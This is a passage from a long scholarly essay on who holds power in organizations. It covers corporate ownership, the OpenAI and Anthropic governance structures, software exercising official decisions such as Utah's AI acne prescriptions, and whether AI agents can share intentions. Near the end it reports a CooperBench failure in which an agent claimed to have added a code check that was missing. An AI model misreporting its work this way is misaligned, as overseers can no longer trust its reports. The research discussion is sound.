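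Controlling owners were much more common outside the United States. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer traced the votes in the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy countries. Using the same 20% threshold, they found that 36% of the companies had no controlling owner, while families controlled 30% and governments 18%. Only four of the 20 American companies had a controlling owner, and none of the 20 British ones did. In Mexico, families controlled all 20. Members of the controlling family often held senior management posts, so ownership and control had hardly separated in those companies.

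Zeitlin and La Porta and colleagues disagree with Berle and Means about which people control companies, or in how many countries managers control them. All of them could hold that an organization's power is only the power of its members.

### Index funds and founders

Since the 1990s, many of the votes once spread among small shareholders have passed to fund managers. In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and that their share could reach 40% within two decades. Most of these shares are in index funds, which hold the companies in an index. The money belongs to savers, but employees of the fund managers have mostly decided how to vote, although the managers have begun to let some clients choose.

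Founders of technology companies have moved in the opposite direction, keeping control without most of the shares. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, as did 15 of the 31 technology companies among them. The average over the previous four and a half decades was about 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, takes these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Usually the founders own a class of stock with extra votes. Berle and Means would have classed such companies as controlled through a legal device.

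However many ordinary shares index funds buy, they cannot outvote a founder whose special shares carry a majority of the votes. The founder is still the person who has the power, even though it comes from the rules that give those shares their votes.

### Rights of use and rights to benefit

Investors accept this loss of influence because they benefit in return. In *Loss of Power* (1973), Coleman starts from Berle and Means's observation that a modern organization splits a property right in two. The owner of a shop has both the right to use it and the right to its profits. Someone who exchanges the shop for shares in a chain of shops keeps a right to benefit, which may be worth more than before, but gives the chain the right to use the shop. Coleman argued that people give up power in return for benefits whenever they invest in organizations or join them.

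The paper presents methods for calculating the loss across a whole society. Coleman's earlier measures of voting power can illustrate a small case. Suppose 101 shopkeepers merge their shops and decide by majority which ones to keep open. Each used to decide alone about one shop. Now a shopkeeper's vote decides the outcome only if the other hundred split evenly, which happens in about 8% of the possible patterns of votes. Each has lost most of their control over their own shop but gained the same small chance of deciding about each of the others, so the shopkeepers don't necessarily have less power overall. If they stop attending meetings and leave everything to a manager, they lose most of what they gained too.

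Coleman (1981), in *Authority*, begins with individuals who own rights over their own actions and may transfer those rights. Someone who takes a job at Siemens gives Siemens the right to direct part of their working day in return for a wage. Siemens can give orders only through people, so the employee must also let it delegate that right to supervisors. The supervisors work for a salary too and may not care whether Siemens achieves its aims, which is why organizations of this kind need so much monitoring.

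Coleman said that this theory starts from individuals but ends with "corporate actors" as well as persons. Defenders of the group-agent view can point out that the employee did not transfer any rights to a particular supervisor, and that a new supervisor acquires the previous one's rights without asking the employee. An individualist will answer that a right has no effect until somebody uses it, and that the person who uses it is the supervisor or whoever can direct the supervisor. Coleman insisted that subordinates always choose whether to obey, even under threat, because they have direct control over their own actions.

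### When the chief executive changes

Weak shareholders may mean only that managers are strong. If the company has power of its own, we would expect at least some of its policies to survive a change of managers, even if the new managers would have preferred different ones.

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed just over 500 executives who had each worked for at least two companies, in a sample of about 600 large US companies. They used the executives' moves between companies to separate the effects of individuals from those of organizations, as Best and colleagues later did with Russian procurement officers.

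After an adjustment for the number of variables, a model that included the year, the company and features such as its size accounted for 25% of the variation in how many acquisitions companies made. Adding the executives raised this to 36%. For return on assets, a measure of profit, it raised the figure from 72% to 77%. Executives thus seem to matter, and considerably more for some decisions than for others, but much of the difference in profitability between companies persisted when executives changed.

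For this question, an important weakness of the study is that executives do not move at random. A board that has decided to expand may look for an executive known for acquisitions, and the acquisitions that follow would then be the board's policy as much as the executive's.

C. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) dealt with this problem in *Managers with and without Style* by studying departures that no one at the company had chosen, such as those due to death or illness. If chief executives impose their own styles, policy should change more than usual when a new one takes over after such a departure. Fee and colleagues found no unusual change in these cases, but they found large changes after other departures, such as dismissals. This suggests that companies change course mainly when their boards want a change and choose a chief executive to make it.

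Other studies suggest that chief executives matter more. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish hospital records to see what happened when a chief executive was away sick. Profits and investment fell, especially in family-controlled companies. Other senior executives' stays in hospital had no similar effect. In *Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs* (2017), Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell examined 240 sudden deaths of chief executives between 1950 and 2009. Share prices moved more sharply, up or down, after the later deaths, so investors had apparently come to think that the choice of chief executive mattered more.

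These findings are compatible. A company may do worse while its chief executive is in hospital simply because important work is not getting done. That makes the executive useful, but it does not mean the company's policies would have changed if the executive had wanted them to. Fee and colleagues come closer to testing whether they would have, and their evidence suggests that many policies do not depend on the chief executive's personal preferences.

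The survival of a company's policy after its chief executive dies counts against the idea that the chief executive holds all of the company's power. It does not show that the company itself holds that power, because the directors, who may hold it instead, usually stay. Ruling them out would require evidence that the policy also survived a change of directors, and that the new directors were free to alter it. If competition or lenders forced the policy on everyone, its survival would suggest that neither the company nor its managers had much power over it.

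### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Four days after his dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

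The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, and other people held his post for four days. But the board presumably wanted a working company under a different chief executive, and it could not have that without the staff's help. In Coleman's terms, the employees took back the authority over their own actions that they had given to OpenAI.

This is hard to explain on the office view. Altman had no office at OpenAI during those days, and the directors held the offices with the most formal authority. If power came only from positions, the directors should have won. A defender of the view can reply that Altman had won the staff's loyalty while he was chief executive, and that the staff wanted him back in the post because the post mattered. Both points are true, but they imply that much of his influence did not depend on still being chief executive.

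The group-agent view doesn't explain the case any better. For a company to have power through its board's judgement, the staff must act on that judgement whatever it is, and here they refused. No standing procedure of the company gave employees a say in choosing the chief executive, so it is hard to say that OpenAI's real judgement was the one employees and investors reached and that the board had got it wrong. The employees were more like Ingham and Lovett's latent team, people who could count on one another to act together. The individualist account fits best. A large group of employees, supported by investors, jointly had the power to reverse the board's decision, although no single employee did. Their threat worked because OpenAI could not operate without them, which might not be true of a company whose work was done by AI systems.

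People still disagree about why the board acted. A later review found that it acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety. The board's reason affects whether it was right to act, but not what it was able to do.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), members of a coalition critical of the company, observe in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's control comes from a special share. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% and still choose the board.

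According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a new model is safe enough to release. On paper, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill worries that the prospect of profit will influence them. This overlap would make no difference if only the offices mattered, and not the people who filled them. OpenAI seems to have taken the worry seriously, since the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

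### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave partial control over its board to people with no financial stake in the company. It set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three.

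By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four, a majority. It had filled only three, because one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not yet chosen a successor. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The chief executive could break a tie, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so while the seat was empty, the directors elected by shareholders could have outvoted those appointed by the trust.

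The trust's position was also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. The company's charter contained no such provision, so loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public, and its new charter separated ownership from control more sharply than Berle and Means could have expected. The table below combines Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with later figures from Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

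| Holder | Right to a share of profits | Votes on general matters | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, through one special share | None from this share | 50.1% | Enough votes to elect three |
| Ordinary shareholders, including the public | Yes | 49.9% | Can vote on the same three |
| The trust, through one special share | None | None | Elects four |
| Amazon and Google | Yes, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock | None | None |
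| Employees, through a special class | None from this class | Certain limited matters only | None |

The founders also own roughly a tenth of the company in ordinary shares. Amazon and Google together own almost three times as much and have no ordinary vote. The public paid roughly $94 billion for shares whose holders, according to the company, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". This is a nearly pure case of the exchange Coleman described, in which people give up the right to use something and keep the right to benefit from it.

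Large owners may still have influence in other ways. Google and several chip makers supply Anthropic with computing power or finance, and their contracts specify when it can draw on the money and what happens if it does not pay. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Neither the founders nor the trustees can choose the whole board. If all seven seats are filled, the three directors the founders elect need at least one of the trust's directors to win a vote. That makes the trust's position more secure than it was in October. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.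 They influence whether Anthropic releases a model mainly through their choice of directors.

It is not even clear who would make the final decision on such a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly left the decision to the board. The trust and the founders have had no publicly known open conflict like OpenAI's. Such a conflict would show whether staff and investors would go along with the trust's directors against the founders. Without one, the charter, though good evidence of who has which rights, is only limited evidence of who has power.

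The charter attaches the power of one special share to a position and the power of the other to particular people, a difference that bears on the office view. Trustees hold an office in Weber's sense. They serve renewable one-year terms, choose their own successors, and have the same rights whoever they are. The founders' share belongs to seven named people, and nobody can take their place by taking over their jobs. According to Lichtenberg, the share disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree how to vote it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

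Even the trustees' power depends partly on who they are. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped pick the first trustees. Five trustees who cared mainly about profit would have the same rights as five who cared mainly about safety, but they would probably choose different directors.

Anthropic has tried to make its purpose outlast all of these people. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes provisions that would still bind the directors to the company's public benefit purpose if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to that purpose. On the group-agent view, if the directors kept pursuing the purpose after such a change, it would be a good candidate for the company's own. But the purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and both directors who wanted to release a risky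 model and directors who wanted to hold it back could probably argue that the purpose required their choice.

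## What happens when software exercises an office

Each new trustee of Anthropic's trust has the same rights as the last. If power belongs to the position rather than the person, software that fills the position might exercise it too. English law has treated a civil servant's decision as the minister's own since the Carltona case, and a government could try to treat a program's output the same way. An Australian court has considered what that would require, and Utah has begun to let software do part of a physician's job.

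### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer in Hobart discussed the request with Pintarich by phone and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. According to the resulting letter, which bore a Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later demanded most of the interest.

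Pintarich argued that the tax office had already waived the interest in its letter and could not decide the matter again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument by two judges to one. All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle both the tax and the interest, but they disagreed about whether anyone had decided that it would.

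The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to waive interest requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. The officer had planned to consider it later, and wrongly believed that such a large waiver needed a more senior colleague. Nobody else had considered it either. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought that mix-ups of this kind would be rare.

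Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. Pintarich's letter passed because an authorized officer had handled the request and deliberately had the letter sent. Kerr compared it to a letter that a typist gets wrong and an official signs without checking. A court order is also a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. People could not safely rely on an agency's letters, as Pintarich and the bank had done, if the agency could disown them by pointing to what an official had privately thought. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since the expectation that a human mind lies behind each decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

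The power to waive interest belonged to an office. Legislation gave it to the Commissioner, who had delegated it to the Deputy Commissioner, in whose name the Hobart officer could use it. In the majority's view, somebody in this chain had to think about the interest before the office could waive it. Kerr's test depends more on how people outside the office would understand what it sends them. This is close to Ludwig's idea that institutional acts depend on collective acceptance. Under Kerr's test, a program that routinely handled requests from start to finish could probably make decisions that bind the tax office.

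The case does not settle what courts should say about such a program, because the computer had only produced a letter from a template and had not assessed Pintarich's request. The majority also accepted that its test might not suit every issue. In an earlier case, a council had granted one organization's application to hold a polo tournament on a beach in Western Australia. A court held that the council had thereby refused a rival's application for the same beach and day, even though it had not separately thought about that refusal.

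Legislation can also remove the need for a human mind. Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets a computer program make decisions that stand as those of a government agency. The Act settles whose decision it is in law, roughly as Carltona did for civil servants, but not who had power over the result. Abizadeh's test would require finding someone whose different wishes would have changed what the program did. That might be an official who approved its rules years earlier and has since retired.

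### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software issues new prescriptions for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that practising medicine ordinarily requires a state licence, but Utah's AI office can let a company depart temporarily from the normal rules so that the state can judge the results. Adults with mild to moderate acne answer questions and photograph their faces, and the software chooses a treatment. It can choose only from preapproved options, all currently applied to the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations.

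The pilot has three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's own account.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Must a physician approve before the patient gets the prescription? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | Yes |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | No |
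| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | No |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives slightly different details, with one physician approving prescriptions in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before late December 2026.

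The biggest change comes between the first stage and the second. In the first, the software and the two physicians are like a board of three that must be unanimous, so either physician can block a prescription the software recommends. In the second, the software's recommendation is enough for the patient to get the prescription. A physician who disagrees can presumably stop the treatment, but the patient may have been using the cream for a week by then.

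The third stage weakens this check further. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, and a physician who saw them all would disagree with 4%, or 40 of them. A random sample of 100 would include about four of those 40. Side effects might reveal some of the others, but most would never reach a physician. The company can use a sample to detect that the software is getting worse, but sampling does little for a particular patient who has received the wrong cream.

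Physicians therefore lose the power to settle individual cases at the second stage. It is harder to say who or what gains it. The legal permission belongs to the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a contract between two state bodies and Nolla, not the software. Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the software's outputs cause. Nolla must also follow the safety protocol in its proposal, which can change only if all parties sign. So Nolla and the state control how the software treats patients in general, but neither needs to know anything about the patient whose treatment the software has just chosen.

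The software's discretion is narrow. A dermatologist could prescribe pills, but the software must choose from a list or refer the patient to a clinician. Its fixed jurisdiction and general rules make it in some ways closer to Weber's ideal official than the dermatologist is. On the office view, one can say that it exercises a small part of a physician's power without holding a physician's office. Individualists would say that the power belongs to the people at Nolla who drew up the list and designed the software, and that the software is only their tool. That seems right about the list but less convincing about the choice of one cream over another for a particular face, since perhaps nobody at Nolla had a preference about it. Whether the software could hold that power itself depends on what a system must be like to count as an agent.

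It is also uncertain whether Utah can authorize such prescriptions on its own. In January 2026 the state had allowed another company, Doctronic, to use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce said in a news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), that the system could "legally participate in medical decision-making". According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, in April the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending that pilot. The department pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a reasonable defense of the first phase, but it would not apply to a later phase in which physicians no longer reviewed every refill.

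The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether the Nolla system is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether only licensed human physicians may issue such prescriptions. If federal law does reserve prescribing to humans, the software's prescriptions would lack legal authority, as the order that detained Gerry Adams did, but patients would already have used the medicine.

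### The person who approves

Utah's first stage leaves physicians in control only if they check the recommendations. A high rate of agreement does not show that they do, because physicians who click "approve" without looking produce the same figure as physicians who examine every photograph and agree with the software.

Dahl's measure of power suggests a better test. The state could add deliberately unsuitable recommendations to the queue, without letting them reach patients, and compare how often physicians approve them with how often they approve sound ones. If physicians approve 98% of the sound recommendations and 8% of the unsuitable ones, the difference is 0.90, and their review matters a great deal. If they approve 98% and 90%, the difference is only 0.08, and the software's recommendation largely determines the outcome.

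The majority's test in Pintarich would probably not distinguish these two groups of physicians. The tax officer had formed no view about waiving the interest, but a physician who approves a prescription out of habit has at least concluded that it can be issued. A court could therefore find that the physician made a decision, even though the physician hardly influenced the result.

The same problem arises in war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

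A pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself show that human approval was a formality. One person approving them all would have had almost no time to check anything, but fifty people working in parallel could have spent more than an hour on each. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before. To judge whether approval was a formality, one would need to know how many people approved targets, what information they saw and how often they refused.

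One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Newsweek notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. If a person made the final decision, that person presumably had the right to refuse the target, but whether they could have prevented the deaths depends partly on whether they had any way of finding out that children were in the building.

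### Officials without a will

Some people want software in public office because they distrust human officials. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister for artificial intelligence. Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders free of corruption. But President Bajram Begaj's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella was legally closer to a tool of the prime minister's office than to an officeholder.

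Bribery is only one way officials can misuse their discretion. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) make a more general case for replacing that discretion. They start from Pettit's account of domination, in which only an agent with intentions can dominate anyone. Laws limit officials' power to interfere as they please, but people have to apply the laws, and officials regain some of that power whenever a law leaves them room to choose. For example, police who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" have considerable freedom to decide whom to stop.

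Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable if citizens can contest decisions, have good reason to trust the officials and share equal influence over the laws, and if the laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even if all these conditions hold, a person whom the police search is still subject to an officer's will. They argue that an automated system has no will, so it cannot dominate anyone. It also applies the same rules to everyone, and nobody has to flatter it or worry about its mood. A shopkeeper who owes tax would no longer depend on whether the inspector happened to be lenient.

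One objection is that the shopkeeper now depends on whoever designed the system. If officials can choose its rules as they like, the software merely carries out their will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a designer with too much discretion must choose general rules in advance, without deciding what to do about each person, so people can learn the rules and plan around them. They also argue that automated rules, like laws, need not impose anyone's private will if they come from the people's representatives, citizens can contest the results, and the system uses only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm would fail these conditions, because customers have no equal say in choosing the bankers and may have no way to contest a refusal.

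The first reply is sound as long as designers fix the rules in advance. A designer who has never heard of a particular shopkeeper has only a limited kind of power over the shop, like the shareholders who chose a company's voting rule years before it closed a plant. But if the designer can read the shopkeeper's file and change the system that afternoon, someone again has discretion over individual cases, and the shopkeeper may not know who. A system whose rules nobody can state would also be hard to plan around. Sparks and Jayaram recognize this when they say that predictability requires a sufficiently transparent system.

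Their second reply makes the benefit depend on political conditions much like those Pettit sets for human officials. If a government does not meet them, its software may well carry out the will of the people in charge. If citizens can appeal to a human, as Pettit's conditions might suggest, human discretion also returns at that stage. Sparks and Jayaram accept this and suggest it may be a reason to automate appeals too. They add that automating only the initial decision still helps, since that decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it.

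The premise that automated systems are not agents is also open to doubt. By the standard Pettit uses in *Five elements of group agency*, a robot that sets bottles upright is an agent, so a system that pursued unpaid taxes in several ways might be one too. The fact that it is a machine would then no longer rule out its dominating people, though adequate control over it still might. Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a possibility they considered remote in 2022.

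Some philosophers deny that domination requires a will. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. The mugger could overpower both men and women, but Gädeke thinks that only the women are dominated, because the society would punish an attack on a man. On this view, domination depends on the unequal standing that the society gives people. If that is right, removing officials' discretion does not by itself protect people from domination. An automated system that consistently applied the rules of a caste society would still keep the lower castes subordinate.

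Sparks and Jayaram also see a problem with automation even when it works as intended. People can resent or blame a judge who treats them badly, and the judge may feel this. They can criticize a program, but it makes little sense to resent it. They can blame its designer, but the further the designer is from the decision, the more easily the designer can claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Sparks and Jayaram think that being able to hold officials to account in this personal way may be part of living together as equals. Under Utah's agreement with Nolla, a patient whom the software harms may have a company to sue, but in the second and third stages there may be no physician who chose the treatment and can explain why.

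## Whether AI systems can share intentions with people

When software recommends an acne cream and a physician approves it, the two may have prescribed it together, or the physician may only have used a tool. Individualists need to tell these cases apart because they explain organizations in terms of people who intend to do things together. Ludwig holds in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* that every sort of social practice involves such collective behaviour. An AI system that could take part in it might be a member of an organization in the way a clerk is, while one that could not would seem to be part of the equipment.

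Suppose a hospital's purchasing team consists of Ruth, Omar and an AI agent (a program that can carry out a task with many steps without waiting for instructions). They have until Friday to buy a year's supply of surgical gloves. Ruth controls the $200,000 budget, and Omar knows what the surgeons need. The agent negotiates with suppliers by email and is allowed to accept an offer. The three exchange messages all week, and on Friday the agent accepts an offer of $185,000.

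### Plans that mesh

The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the people in each group intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* sets out several theories of what intending to act together involves.

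Bratman builds a shared intention out of ordinary ones. On this account, the team shares an intention to buy the gloves if

- each of the three intends that they buy the gloves
- each intends that their more detailed plans *mesh*, meaning that all the plans can succeed together
- each intends to act because of the others' intentions as well as their own
- all of this is common knowledge among them.

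Partners must also respond to one another as they work. Two people who both intend to paint a house do not share an intention if one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. Similarly, Ruth and the AI agent would not share an intention to buy the gloves if she planned to pay monthly and it planned to pay at once in return for a discount. Partners must be disposed to resolve such clashes, so it would not be enough for their plans to fit by luck. But they may have different reasons for taking part, as legislators from rival parties do when they pass a law together. It would not matter if Omar wanted to please the surgeons and the AI agent pursued a low price only because its developers had trained it to.

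Bratman describes intentions mainly by the role they play in planning, so the AI agent would need states that last from Monday to Friday, rule out offers that conflict with what the team has settled, and lead it to look for ways to achieve what it intends. This description doesn't require a brain. A file of agreed terms could play part of this role if the AI agent consulted it before each offer and changed it only for a reason. Common knowledge is more demanding, because the AI agent would have to keep track of what Ruth expects of it and what she thinks it expects of her.

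Ludwig similarly treats a *we-intention* as an ordinary intention with a plural content. For example, Ruth intends that the three of them buy the gloves by way of a plan they share. Bratman notes in his review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency* that Ludwig does not require these intentions to be common knowledge. The AI agent could then share the intention with less insight into Ruth's mind, but it would still need some understanding of a purchase as one event that several agents bring about.

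An AI agent may also come closer than a committee to having the many connected attitudes that Ludwig requires of any agent. A committee that approves glove contracts has views on little else, whereas a language model can also discuss latex allergies, hospital budgets and the harm done by a broken promise. Philosophers disagree about whether its answers express beliefs, but if they do, the model has beliefs about a wide range of subjects.

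### Minds and obligations

Searle thought that accounts built from ordinary intentions leave out cooperation. In 1988 Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that a person intends to act with a group if they intend to do their own part, believe that the group can succeed, and believe that the members mutually believe this. Searle imagined business school graduates who have all learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits humanity. Each sets out to get rich as a way of doing their part to help humanity. They seem to meet the conditions, but they are not cooperating. Searle therefore treats collective intentions as primitive, meaning that they cannot be analysed in terms of individual ones (*Collective Intentions and Actions*, 2010, first published in 1990).

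Each person's we-intention is nonetheless in that person's own head and does not depend on anyone else's. A passer-by who helps push a stalled car can intend that "we" push it even if the driver is only stretching before a run. Likewise, Ruth and Omar could each intend to buy the gloves with the AI agent even if it intended nothing, though they would be wrong to think they had a third partner.

To be a partner in a shared intention, the AI agent would need a we-intention of its own. Searle ties mental life closely to biology, and the philosopher Ingvar Johansson quotes him as calling consciousness "a biological feature of human and certain animal brains", like digestion or photosynthesis. If only biological systems can have intentions, the AI agent could work very well with people without sharing an intention with them. But the fact that brains produce consciousness does not show that nothing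 else can, so Searle's comparison does not settle whether the AI agent could have a we-intention.

Margaret Gilbert's theory depends much less on what goes on inside each party. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that people share an intention when they are *jointly committed* to intend something "as a body". If Gina asks Harry, "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?" and Harry says "Sure", that is enough. Gilbert thinks a good theory should meet three criteria:

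- A shared intention does not require a matching personal intention in each party (the disjunction criterion).
- Ordinarily, no party can change or drop it without the others' agreement (the concurrence criterion).
- Each party owes it to the others to act accordingly (the obligation criterion).

The disjunction criterion would not exclude the AI agent merely because it lacks a personal intention to buy gloves. The obligation criterion is harder to meet. The AI agent can type "sure" just as Harry can say it, but it would also need the standing to owe Ruth and Omar something and to be owed something by them. If it accepts a worse offer than the one they agreed on, Ruth can correct it or switch it off, but it is doubtful that it has wronged her. If Ruth cancels the purchase on Wednesday, she should probably tell Omar, but few people would think she also owed it to the AI agent to tell it. The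 company that supplies the AI agent may owe the hospital a working product, but that obligation comes from a contract between two organizations and does not make the software a party to the team's plan.

Some philosophers find Gilbert's concurrence criterion too strict even for people, because it does not let anyone withdraw on their own. A weaker rule would help explain why Ruth can cancel without the AI agent's consent, but it would not explain how software could owe her anything.

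Tuomela's later work is also less reductive than the 1988 account. People who act in what Tuomela calls the *we-mode* share the group's reasons, so Bratman's rival legislators would not qualify. To act in the we-mode, the AI agent would have to refuse an unreliable supplier because the surgeons need gloves, not merely because its instructions forbid late delivery. Suppose a supplier offers cheap latex gloves, which the instructions don't cover, and the AI agent has seen a message that two surgeons are allergic to latex. If it turns the offer down or asks Omar about it, that is some evidence that it is guided by the team's reasons. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a human buyer who cared only about a salary might do the same.

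The view furthest from individualism attributes the intention to the group and not to its members at all. Stoutland (2008) argues in *The Ontology of Social Agency* that an agent can intend only its own actions, so no individual can intend that "we" do something. A company can aim at a sales figure that none of its managers wanted, because the figure was a compromise. Similarly, the purchasing team may have settled on a limit of $190,000 that neither Ruth nor Omar would have chosen. If the intention to keep to that limit is the team's, the AI agent can help carry it out without intending anything. But Stoutland accepts that groups would have no attitudes if their members had none, so at least one member of the team must have attitudes.

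### Whether AI agents keep to joint plans

No agreed test shows whether an AI agent has intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers formal definitions, but acknowledges that none is universally accepted and that ascribing intent to artificial agents is contentious. A practical approach is to change the circumstances and see how the agent responds. If an AI agent mentions a cheaper rival to bring a supplier's price down, it should stop once the supplier matches the rival's price. If it keeps mentioning the rival, it probably wasn't trying to get a lower price.

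Bratman's conditions also require that the AI agent keep to a joint plan, and researchers have tested this mainly by pairing AI agents with each other. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same software. They worked on separate copies but could message each other. The features were compatible but often affected the same lines of code. Pairs that used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that wrote both features.

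Messages reduced clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it had not been told. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at a particular place and later said it had, but the code was missing. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions.

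The first two causes correspond to different conditions of Bratman's, responsiveness to a partner and persistence in one's own part. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) comes closer to separating them. Two agents shared a limited stock of resources, such as wood and stone, which each needed for its own projects. They exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders at the same time. If their orders together exceeded the stock, both got nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each, using only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information.

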